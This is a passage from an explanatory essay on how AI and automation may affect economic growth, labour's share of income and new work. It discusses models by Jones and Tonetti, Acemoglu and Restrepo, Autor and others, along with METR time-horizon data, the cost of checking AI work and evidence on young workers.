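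The 19 percent estimate leaves out one of Baumol's premises, that workers can move between jobs. The formula keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, as if everyone who used to do cognitive work stopped working. If they instead moved into the remaining human jobs and were just as good at them as the people already there, the labor available for those jobs would double. With σ still at 0.3 and no new capital, output would rise by 48 percent. Many would be worse at their new jobs, so the true figure is probably between 19 and 48 percent. The formula also ignores any speedup in research, which Jones and Tonetti add in their simulations.

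### How much of past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti use the task model and assume that tasks are complements. Suppose a warehouse task costs $20 an hour by hand and $30 by machine, and the machine's cost falls 5 percent a year. After about eight years the costs are equal and the warehouse switches to the machine. The switch saves almost nothing at first, but twenty years later the machine costs about $7 an hour. The gain from automation comes from the task improving at the machine's pace instead of a person's.

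This leads to their main equation, where productivity growth means total factor productivity, the growth in output that isn't due to using more capital or labor:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any gains from other sources such as new products. Jones and Tonetti then estimate the parts for American private business from 1950 to 2023:

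1. Output per hour, adjusted for changes in labor's share, grew 2.3 percent a year. This is how fast labor as a whole became more productive.
2. Part of that growth came from concentrating people on fewer tasks. In an average year, machines took over 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. With σ at 0.3, this accounts for 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points.
3. The remainder, the baseline, is about −0.1 percent a year.
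4. Total factor productivity grew 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 35 percent. To make up the difference, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

A baseline of about zero is more plausible than it sounds, because the official data already count the gains from more schooling separately. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a college graduate without a computer is at inverting matrices today than an equally educated one was in 1950, and the answer is probably not much.

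They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost nothing. Further progress in machines would then have had almost no effect on total output, and 87 percent of the period's productivity growth would not have happened. For individual industries, the calculation mostly starts in 1987, so less growth is lost.

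| Sector | Share of remaining human tasks automated per year | Machine improvement minus human improvement | Productivity growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business (from 1950) | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture (from 1950) | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers (from 1987) | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles (from 1987) | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail (from 1987) | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
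| Software (from 1987) | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The figures in the last two columns are minimums if the tasks machines take over use at least as much labor as the average task people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption by citing Moravec's paradox, since the work that takes people longest is often easy for machines.

### Asking ChatGPT when work was automated

No official statistics record what fraction of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it from the history of each industry. The tool first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry that already existed at the start of the period and that people could do in principle. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at several dates. By these estimates, the average share of tasks done by machines in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to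 81 percent in 2023.

The results depend heavily on these estimates. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, machines in private business improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and in software the minimum becomes negative. The claim that machines lead by at least 3 points in every sector would then have little support. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They have used Google's Gemini as a check and plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure the uncertainty.

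Repeating it won't remove every problem, because the average gives each task equal weight and so depends on how finely the list divides the work. A list with "drive the truck" as one entry gives a different average from one that separates steering, navigating, loading and talking to the customer. The published prompt for motor vehicles also shows signs of haste. It includes an instruction to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, which presumably came from the agriculture prompt.

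The estimate also depends on σ. Freezing automation in 1950 would have reduced productivity growth by 57 percent if σ is 0.1, and by 134 percent if σ is 0.5, meaning that productivity would have fallen. Automation explains more than half of growth in both cases, so that conclusion is more robust than the 87 percent figure, as long as the automation rate is roughly right.

### Two simulations of the future

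To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This raises output, which funds more research.

One simulation continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would have been with steady growth. In the other, machines throughout the economy start improving as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth begins at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In Jones's updated slides from May 2026, people in the slow simulation are 15 percent richer in 2060, and growth in the fast one reaches 13 percent by 2040.

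Each simulation has three versions, which differ in what happens to the last human tasks.

| Last human tasks | Capital's share of income | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of tasks stay human forever | Falls to 0% | Eventually slows to 0.5% a year |
| Human tasks shrink toward zero but never reach it | Stays near 36% | Slow simulation: rises toward 19% a year. Fast simulation: explodes |
| Machines eventually do everything | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

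The first row shows Baumol's cost disease in its purest form. Machines do 97 percent of tasks almost for free, so nearly all income goes to the people doing the other 3 percent, and the economy can grow only as fast as they improve. Jones and Tonetti assume they improve by 0.5 percent a year, a figure chosen by introspection. In the last row, the fast simulation gives infinite income before 2060. That is impossible in a real economy, so something the model leaves out would have become the constraint by then.

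In the slow simulation, the three versions are almost indistinguishable for 75 years. For most of that time, no one could tell from growth statistics whether workers would end up with all of the economy's income or none of it.

Whether growth explodes in the middle row depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth pays for enough research to produce a faster one. They approximate it as

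Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth rate of output.

With σ at 0.3 and output growing 3 percent a year, Φ is about 1 for private business and 2 for computers. Private business is so close to the threshold that raising σ to 0.5, which takes its Φ to 1.3, would make growth explode in the slow simulation too. The January version used 0.5, and growth did explode, though only after 178 years by a rough calculation in Jones and Tonetti's slides. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of their February talk, describes explosive growth after a 75-year delay. By March, σ was 0.3, and growth in the slow simulation no longer exploded unless machines eventually did everything.

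### Objections about σ and the pace of automation

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will progress. The replies to Jones and Tonetti involve both kinds of disagreement.

The blog Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fast simulation. It argues that σ stops mattering once the bottlenecks are no longer human labor, so the important question is when general-purpose robots will arrive. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that they think people will keep for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030, AI will be more productive than people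 at any of these jobs that growth requires. It adds that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI that can learn many different tasks had much effect.

For machines to take over nine tenths of the remaining human tasks by 2036, the automation rate would have to average 23 percent a year, compared with a past rate of 4 percent in the computer industry. Bayesian Investor points to the evaluator METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, and argues that physical work will follow the same pattern. But METR's tasks are largely software, where an AI system can try again thousands of times without breaking anything, so they are weak evidence about physical work such as dementia care.

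Bayesian Investor is right that human labor stops being a bottleneck once machines can do the work. If energy or land becomes the next bottleneck, σ still determines how much it limits output, as the last column of the table of free tasks shows. With one fixed input that earns 5 percent of income, unlimited amounts of everything else multiply output by 3.6 if σ is 0.3 and by 20 if σ is 0.5.

In *Why Economists and AI Optimists Talk Past Each Other*, Coey (2026) questions the model's assumption that a single stock of ideas improves every task, arguing that real inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks because that would be most profitable. Coey also suggests adding "digital labor", which investors could expand as quickly as they liked, and thinks AI might change parameters that the model treats as fixed, such as research productivity.

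These suggestions are reasonable, but they don't all imply faster growth than in the past. Inventors already had a strong incentive to work on bottlenecks after 1950, and machines still took over only about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Digital labor also adds less than it seems to, since the model already counts any machine that does a person's task as capital. The main difference would be that a general AI worker might become competitive at many tasks at once, while machines in the model become competitive at one task after another.

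### Intelligence without matching physical capacity

AI could also improve much faster than the machines that act on the physical world. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work could be done remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical even though they require a lot of thought. The two sectors are complements. For example, a recipe is useless without a cook, and even a much better recipe doesn't let the cook serve ten times as many people.

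A simple version shows what they mean by saturation. Suppose the sectors start out equally important, σ between them is 0.5, and physical output stays fixed. Doubling intelligence raises total output by 33 percent. Ten times as much raises it by 82 percent, a hundred times as much raises it by 98 percent, and no amount of intelligence can double it.

Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that the returns to intelligence diminish among people. People with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and the very highest earners have slightly lower average cognitive ability than those just below them. Each additional researcher also seems to contribute less to science than earlier ones. But all of this evidence comes from human-level intelligence working with human bodies and institutions. It is weak evidence about an AI that could design a better robot, because the robot would expand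 the physical sector too.

The effect on wages depends on how quickly AI capital grows. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, AI capital is fixed, and wages rise and then fall as AI takes over intelligence tasks and workers crowd into physical ones. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the transition and level off some time after people have all left intelligence work. The fastest AI growth is good for wages in this model because physical work stays scarce and people can still do it. That would no longer hold if robots could do it too.

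### What would be slow after full automation?

Once machines can do everything, the slowest input could be a physical process. Wheat takes months to ripen, and testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. More AI researchers can run more trials at once, but they can't shorten the wait unless they find a reliable substitute for the trial.

Energy, which Bayesian Investor expects to limit growth after 2030, is different because people can produce more of it. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so energy could be very expensive during a rapid expansion of AI and cheaper afterward. In the long run, the main limits on energy may be the land and materials needed to capture it.

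Land is the clearest permanent case because, as Conversable Economist points out, AI won't create more of it. People can use less land by building taller and farming indoors, so its σ might be higher than 0.3, but the amount near any city stays the same. If land became the bottleneck, its owners would be in the same position as Baumol's musicians, supplying something that progress elsewhere kept making more valuable.

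Regulation can also slow automation for decades. Jones gives the self-driving car as an example of a slow transformation, since it was still spreading more than twenty years after a team won the US Defense Department's desert race in 2005. Much of that delay was technical, but self-driving cars also need permits and insurers. Similarly, a rule that requires a human doctor's signature can preserve a human bottleneck after the technical reason for it has gone, and while the rule lasts, the income goes to whoever is allowed to sign. This kind of bottleneck differs from land because a government can change the rule in a day.

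Consumers' time may be the hardest limit to escape. When a quartet plays for half an hour to an audience of 200, the players spend two hours in total and the listeners spend a hundred. Replacing the players with machines saves only the players' two hours. Someone rich enough to commission a thousand performances a day would still have time to hear only about thirty. Recordings and faster transport save listeners a little time, but people can't copy themselves to enjoy two concerts at once. This scarcity depends on a human trait as much as the scarcity of musicians' time did, but people aren't paid to listen, so it would do nothing to support labor's share of income.

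## Why has new work kept appearing for people?

Cost disease explains how people can keep a large share of income while doing a shrinking share of tasks, but not why so many people now have jobs that didn't exist a century ago. In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle", and in 1910 as "Inventor, aeroplane". By 1950, enough people designed aircraft for the Census Bureau to add "Airplane designer" to its index of job titles. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues used that index to estimate how much American work is new.

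### Counting job titles

People describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and clerks match each answer to an index of about 35,000 titles. When clerks keep seeing a title that doesn't fit, managers decide whether the work is distinct and common enough to add. They added "Mental-health counselor" in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and excluded titles that only reworded existing ones. For example, they didn't count "Software applications developer" as new work because the index already had "Software developer".

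"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940. The figure is 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers.

These figures are approximate because the Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title. If 60 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, Autor and colleagues assume that 60 percent of its workers hold new ones. They checked this method against individual answers to the 1940 census. In occupations with more new titles, more people did hold them, but less than proportionately. The true share of workers in new titles in 2018 may therefore be below 60 percent, although the 1940 check may understate the share because titles that were new then had had little time to spread. The index also keeps many titles after the work has died out, so it can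 be used to measure how much work has appeared but not how much has disappeared.

Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same kinds of occupation as existing work, including middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980, it has appeared mainly in highly paid professions and, for people without a college education, in low-paid personal and health services.

### Which inventions create jobs

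Some technologies replace people, while others give them new work. Autor and colleagues sorted American patents by comparing their text with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled workers' tasks, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces. For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing counts as automation for mail handlers. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for beauty workers, and "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000. A patent can also do both, as with software for storing confidential records, which creates work for computer scientists and takes it from billing clerks.

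Occupations with 10 percent more augmentation patents gained new titles about 1.8 percent faster over a decade. When Autor and colleagues account for augmentation, automation patents barely predict new titles. Without that adjustment they seem to, but only because the same occupations tend to attract both kinds of patent. Machines that do existing jobs more cheaply don't seem, by themselves, to create new kinds of work in the same occupation.

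Because patents and jobs could both be responding to something else, such as a growing industry, Autor and colleagues looked at patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier. They still found that augmentation created new titles and raised employment in an occupation, while automation lowered employment and created no new titles.

Demand also affects how quickly new work appears. New job titles appeared more slowly in occupations that lost customers to Chinese imports, and faster in those that gained customers as the population changed. This helps explain the new work in personal services, where technology has contributed less. The census added tattooers to its list of job titles in 1950, for example, and drama therapists in 2018.

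### Displacement and reinstatement

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied the same question using the labor share in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They use "displacement" for the loss of demand for workers when machines take over tasks, and "reinstatement" for the gain when new tasks appear. They could not observe tasks directly, so for each industry they calculated how much the labor share should have changed because of changes in wages and the cost of capital. If the actual share ended a five-year period lower than this calculation implied, they counted the difference as displacement. If it ended higher, they counted the difference as reinstatement.

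| | Displacement per year | Reinstatement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% |

In the first period the two nearly cancel out. In the second, the difference of 0.35 points a year adds up to a loss of about 10 percent of labor demand over thirty years.

The method has two weaknesses. If an industry automates some tasks and creates others in the same five years, the two offset each other and the method detects neither. It may also count a fall in the labor share as displacement when the cause was something else, such as market power.

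The patent data provide some independent support. The relationship between augmentation patents and new titles was about half as strong after 1980 as before. Autor and colleagues also find signs that automation has reduced demand for workers more since 1980 than it did before, while the benefit from augmentation has not grown to match. They warn that their measures aren't precise enough to settle this.

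### A race between machines and new tasks

In 2018, Acemoglu and Restrepo published a model, *The Race between Man and Machine*, that explains why automation and new work might stay in balance for so long. It arranges tasks in a line from oldest to newest:

1. The economy uses a fixed number of tasks at any time. Machines can do the older ones, up to some point on the line, and people do the rest.
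2. Automation moves that point towards the newer tasks, so people have fewer tasks left.
3. Inventors also add tasks at the new end. Each replaces the oldest task in use, which machines usually do, so people have more tasks again.
4. The labor share stays constant if both ends move at the same speed.

Prices keep automation and the creation of new work moving at similar speeds. Suppose a machine can do an hour of a person's work for $20 and the wage is $30, so automating the job saves $10. If a wave of automation pushes the wage down to $25, the next machine saves only $5. New services that need people also become cheaper to run, so profit-seeking inventors have less reason to automate and more reason to create work for people. If new tasks appear faster than automation replaces old ones, wages rise and automation becomes more profitable.

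This correction fails if machines become so cheap relative to wages that automation remains the better investment even after wages have fallen. Machines then end up doing every task. Acemoglu and Restrepo borrow an analogy from the economist Wassily Leontief and compare this outcome to what happened to horses, for which people did not invent enough new jobs even though horses were cheap.

The model also assumes that people start with an advantage in new tasks, and that this advantage is greatest in the newest ones. In the model, machines can't do a new task at all until someone works out how to automate it. This was a reasonable assumption about the machines of the past. A mail sorter can only sort mail, so automating another job means designing another machine. A person can start on unfamiliar work after an explanation and some practice, as the Wright brothers, who sold bicycles, did when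 they built an airplane.

This pattern therefore depends on people being more versatile than machines. Suppose people could be copied but machines were still as specialized as a mail sorter. New kinds of work would keep appearing for people and their copies, though the copies would hold wages down. If instead nobody could be copied but machines could learn a new task as quickly as a person can, there would be no particular reason for new tasks to go to people. There would still be no fixed "lump of labor", because there would always be more to do, but machines could do the additional work too.

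### From thirty years to one

New tasks support more human work when they take longer to automate. For example, an economy might have 100 tasks that each receive 1 percent of spending, with two new tasks appearing and two old ones falling out of use every year. If machines take 30 years to learn a new task, there are always 60 tasks that only people can do. The next table shows what happens when machines learn faster.

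| Years from creation to automation | Tasks only people can do | New tasks needed each year to keep 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 60 |

With a lag of one year, the economy invents as much new work as before and that work still raises output, but only 2 percent of spending goes to tasks that need people. Two tasks can't employ everyone at a good wage, because people would crowd into them until pay fell to what a machine costs for the same output. Everyone else would have to compete with machines at that price.

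AI might also help people invent tasks faster. But to keep 60 tasks for people with a one-year lag, the economy would have to replace 60 percent of all its tasks every year, and most workers would have to change to a new kind of work each year.

People also lose work while the lag is shrinking, even if it never becomes that short. If the lag shortens by one year every year, machines in this example take over four tasks a year while only two new ones appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo found the same ratio of new to automated tasks for the years after 1987. Such a ratio can therefore arise even if inventors are creating as much new work as ever.

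Much new work is also less novel than its job title suggests. Autor and colleagues note that it often consists of new expertise within an existing trade, as when electricians learned to install solar panels. An AI system that could already do the older parts of such a job would only have to learn the new parts.

### How long a task AI can finish

No statistic measures the lag directly. The closest regular measurement is the evaluator METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. If an agent has a 50 percent horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on software tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent may need only a few minutes.

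When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, the best model had a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and reported that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, in about ten months AI could complete tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, and in less than two years tasks that take a person a year, with a 50 percent success rate.

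METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about four months. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

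Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so some of the early growth in horizons was easy to achieve. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. The best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks can't explain the growth since then.

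A bigger problem is that METR's tasks may not resemble ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times the lengths in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Naam's figures for real tasks come to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google.

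A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by about 18 months if both grew at METR's rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October. If so, the delay is getting longer. Four months of data from inside one company can't establish a trend, but they are a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast for whole jobs.

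Even a perfect measure of task length wouldn't show how quickly AI learns a new kind of work. A model with general abilities might be able to do a new task as soon as someone invents it, but if a model needs training on each kind of work, the lag depends on how soon developers can collect examples and build a way to score attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and is rewarded for success. This method works best when a computer can check the answer. The lag may therefore already be short for new work with clear right answers, and much longer for work whose success is hard to define or takes years to judge.

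### Work that is hard to check

The cost of checking also determines whether a success rate of one half is useful. Suppose a person does a job for $500, and an AI system attempts it for $5 and succeeds half the time. If an automatic test can check each attempt for $1, the company can repeat the attempt until one passes, which takes two tries and costs $12 on average. If a person has to check each attempt for $300, the average cost rises to $610, and it's cheaper to have a person do the job.

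In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of future human work on this difference. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly with more compute and data, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. They point out that people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because a user can judge these in seconds. As AI takes on longer and riskier jobs, they expect verification to become the main limit on the economy. People would decide what they want done, machines would do it, and people would check and take responsibility for the result.

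Current tests show that such work still exists. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its staff to use, and the staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In tests described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task drawn from the group's own work. The models tended to stick with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

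They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which matters for whether AI can check AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that a model may share the blind spots of the model it is checking, and Epoch AI's result suggests that current models have this problem.

These weaknesses may not last. Faisal reports that a year earlier METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate how fast models are improving at them, so that rate can't be compared with the 3.6-month doubling time for checkable work.

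Even if people remained better than AI at checking work, checking could employ far fewer of them than the work it replaced. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a contract and one hour to check one written by AI. Clients would have to want ten times as many contracts to keep the same number of lawyers busy. Demand for software has sometimes grown that much as prices fell, but most people wouldn't need ten times as many wills.

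Catalini and colleagues also expect people to earn money by taking responsibility for what AI does. Much of that income would probably go to owners of capital, because an insurance company can cover a billion-dollar loss, while a person can pay only up to what they own. People might assess the risk for the insurer, but that is another form of checking.

The firms that would employ the checkers create two further pressures. Experts who record their judgments supply the data needed to train their replacements. Firms may also skip checking if mistakes would mostly hurt someone else. Catalini and colleagues fear that this would fill the economy with work that scores well on every measure but doesn't do what people wanted. Checking could then be extremely valuable to society while few people were paid to do it.

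Restrepo would treat verification like any other task. He lists decision making and science among the bottlenecks and judicial work among the supplementary tasks. Under full automation, the cost of compute caps pay for both kinds of task. So if an AI checker becomes reliable enough at some finite cost, that cost will cap what a human checker can earn. Catalini and colleagues avoid this conclusion mainly by assuming that verification stays tied to human biology. They need to support that assumption better, especially since they think AI will keep turning unmeasured work into work that machines can measure. Customers may still prefer a person for some services, but that preference doesn't depend on people being better at new tasks.

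### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is shortening the lag, entry-level office work is a likely place to see it, because beginners do many of the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. Evidence published in 2026 is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment.

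Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slump. A slump that hit all young workers equally couldn't explain the American and French gaps between more and less exposed jobs, but a downturn concentrated in technology companies could, because many of the most exposed jobs are in software.

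None of these studies can show whether AI is creating enough new work to replace the jobs it removes. The Census Bureau adds a new title to its index only after enough people have written it on their forms, and it made few updates between 2000 and 2010. AI may already have created jobs whose titles the Bureau won't add for years.

Fewer openings for beginners could eventually reduce the supply of experts. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". People learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts, so a firm that automates those parts stops training its future checkers. A 19 percent gap would shrink a profession only slowly. If checking takes ten years to learn and careers last another thirty, a permanent 19 percent cut in new entrants would not change the number of checkers for the first decade, and would then reduce it by about 0.6 percent of its original level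 each year. The remaining experts might earn more as they became scarcer. Catalini and colleagues also think practice on AI simulations could make up for some of the lost experience by helping beginners learn faster.

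## Does steady growth depend on the number of people?

A shortage of experts would affect more than their own professions, because experts also find the ideas that raise everyone's income. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, an almost twentyfold increase. The Great Depression and the Second World War moved income away from this trend only temporarily.

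Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, lists inventions of those years, including the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Many of them also automated part of research, through better scientific instruments. Yet none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. The economy may have needed all of them just to keep growing at 2 percent.

### Falling research productivity

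Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Many theories of growth assume that research productivity is constant. A fixed number of researchers then produces the same percentage growth every year, and ten times as many produce ten times the growth.

Bloom and colleagues divided American spending on research, software and similar investments by the earnings of college-educated men to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

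The clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or 35 percent growth a year. Chip companies kept up this pace only by raising their research effort 18-fold. The effort that produced 35 percent growth in 1971 would have produced about 2 percent in 2014. The estimated increase depends on which companies' research is counted, but even the most cautious estimate for the whole industry is 8-fold.

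Research productivity also fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, and at more than 85 percent of the firms in the sample. But it rose slightly for cotton by one measure, and cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s. From then until 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than 8 to just over 1.

An OECD essay describes a disagreement about how to interpret these numbers. American corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, with roughly constant research. Ideas seem as easy to find as ever if progress is measured in bushels, but harder to find if it is measured as a growth rate. That rate fell from 1.5 to 1.0 percent because 1.5 bushels is a smaller percentage of a larger harvest.

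Bloom and colleagues measure gains in percentages, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. Percentages are the right measure for explaining steady growth of 2 percent. Measuring absolute gains instead leads to the same conclusion for the American economy as a whole, because research productivity has fallen so far that even equal absolute gains now take more researchers.

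### Why growth depends on population

Semi-endogenous growth theory explains how growth could stay steady while research became less productive. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) starts from Paul Romer's observation that any number of people can use the same idea. A million office workers need a million computers, but someone has to write their spreadsheet program just once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person.

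Let A be the level of technology and R the number of researchers. In the simplest version, income per person is proportional to A, and technology grows at the rate

growth of A = c × R ÷ A^β

where c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, for example, each researcher adds half as much to growth once technology has doubled.

For growth to stay constant, R has to increase as fast as A^β, which grows β times as fast as A. So

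growth of A = growth of R ÷ β.

The number of researchers can't outgrow the population forever, because eventually everyone would be a researcher. In the long run, income per person grows at n ÷ β, where n is the population growth rate. If the population stops growing, the number of researchers eventually stops growing too, and income growth gradually fades.

*The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) ties long-run growth to the number of people searching for ideas worldwide rather than in any one country, because a country can grow by using ideas from elsewhere, as Singapore mostly does.

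Bloom and colleagues estimate β, which measures how much harder each advance makes the next, at 3.4 for the American economy and 0.2 for chips. Each advance in chips made the next only slightly harder, but the industry advanced so far that its research productivity still fell quickly. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) implies a β of about 2.6 for the economy, since productivity grew 1.61 percent a year while the number of researchers grew 4.2 percent.

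With β at 3.4, population growth of 1 percent a year supports income growth of only 0.3 percent. Jones calculates that population growth accounts for about 20 percent of American growth since 1950. The rest came from more schooling, better use of people's talents and a rising share of people doing research. All of these have limits. For example, a researcher with 20 years of education is more productive than one with 10, but years of study can't keep increasing forever.

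The 2 percent growth rate is therefore less dependable than 150 years of data suggest. If Jones is right, growth would eventually have slowed even without AI, unless other countries supplied many more researchers. He thinks they might, because China and India have only recently begun to use much of their scientific talent, and women are still underrepresented among inventors.

### A shrinking population

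Growth would fade faster if the population shrank. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) cites United Nations data showing that women in high-income countries have about 1.7 children on average, too few to keep a population constant without immigration.

Suppose the population and the number of researchers both shrink by 1 percent a year. The total amount of research that people will ever do is then finite. It equals what today's researchers would do in 100 years if their number stayed constant.

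The growth equation implies that each researcher adds the same amount to A^β every year. If β is 3 and technology (A) is growing by 1 percent a year, today's researchers add 3 percent of the current A³ annually. If all future research amounts to a hundred years of their work, it adds 300 percent, so A³ quadruples and A rises by 59 percent. Income per person then never gets more than 59 percent above today's level. Jones's own estimates range from 60 to 90 percent.

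A constant population would avoid this limit. Income growth would keep slowing, but income would eventually pass any given level. The forecast of a permanently shrinking population is also uncertain. Jones notes that groups with high fertility could make up a growing share of the population, which might end the decline.

### Researchers that factories can make

Population limits growth in this theory because researchers can't be manufactured. A country that wants twice as many can move people into research from other jobs, but once it runs out of people to move, it has to wait for a larger generation to grow up.

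Restrepo removes this limit by letting compute do research. He assumes that every research and production task is a bottleneck, that machines can do each one with a finite amount of compute, and that a fixed fraction of compute goes to research. Human scientists can keep working, but their contribution becomes negligible as compute grows.

Research effort then grows at the same rate as compute, g. The growth equation has the same form as before, so technology grows at g ÷ β. Output is proportional to technology multiplied by the compute used in production, which gives

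growth of output = g + g ÷ β = g × (1 + 1/β).

The table compares long-run growth rates when β is 3.4.

| Who does the work | Technology | Total output | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, growing 1% a year | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| People, shrinking 1% a year | 0% | −1% | 0% |
| Compute growing 20% a year, constant population | 5.9% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Compute growing 20% a year, population shrinking 1% | 5.9% | 25.9% | 26.9% |

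Restrepo's formula also describes the growth of total output in Jones's economy, with population growth in place of g. In the first row, total output grows by 1 percent × (1 + 1/3.4), or 1.3 percent. Most of that growth goes to supporting the additional people. Additional computers use electricity, but they don't need a share of the goods people consume, so the existing population can have all the growth. Most of the added income would go to whoever owns the compute.

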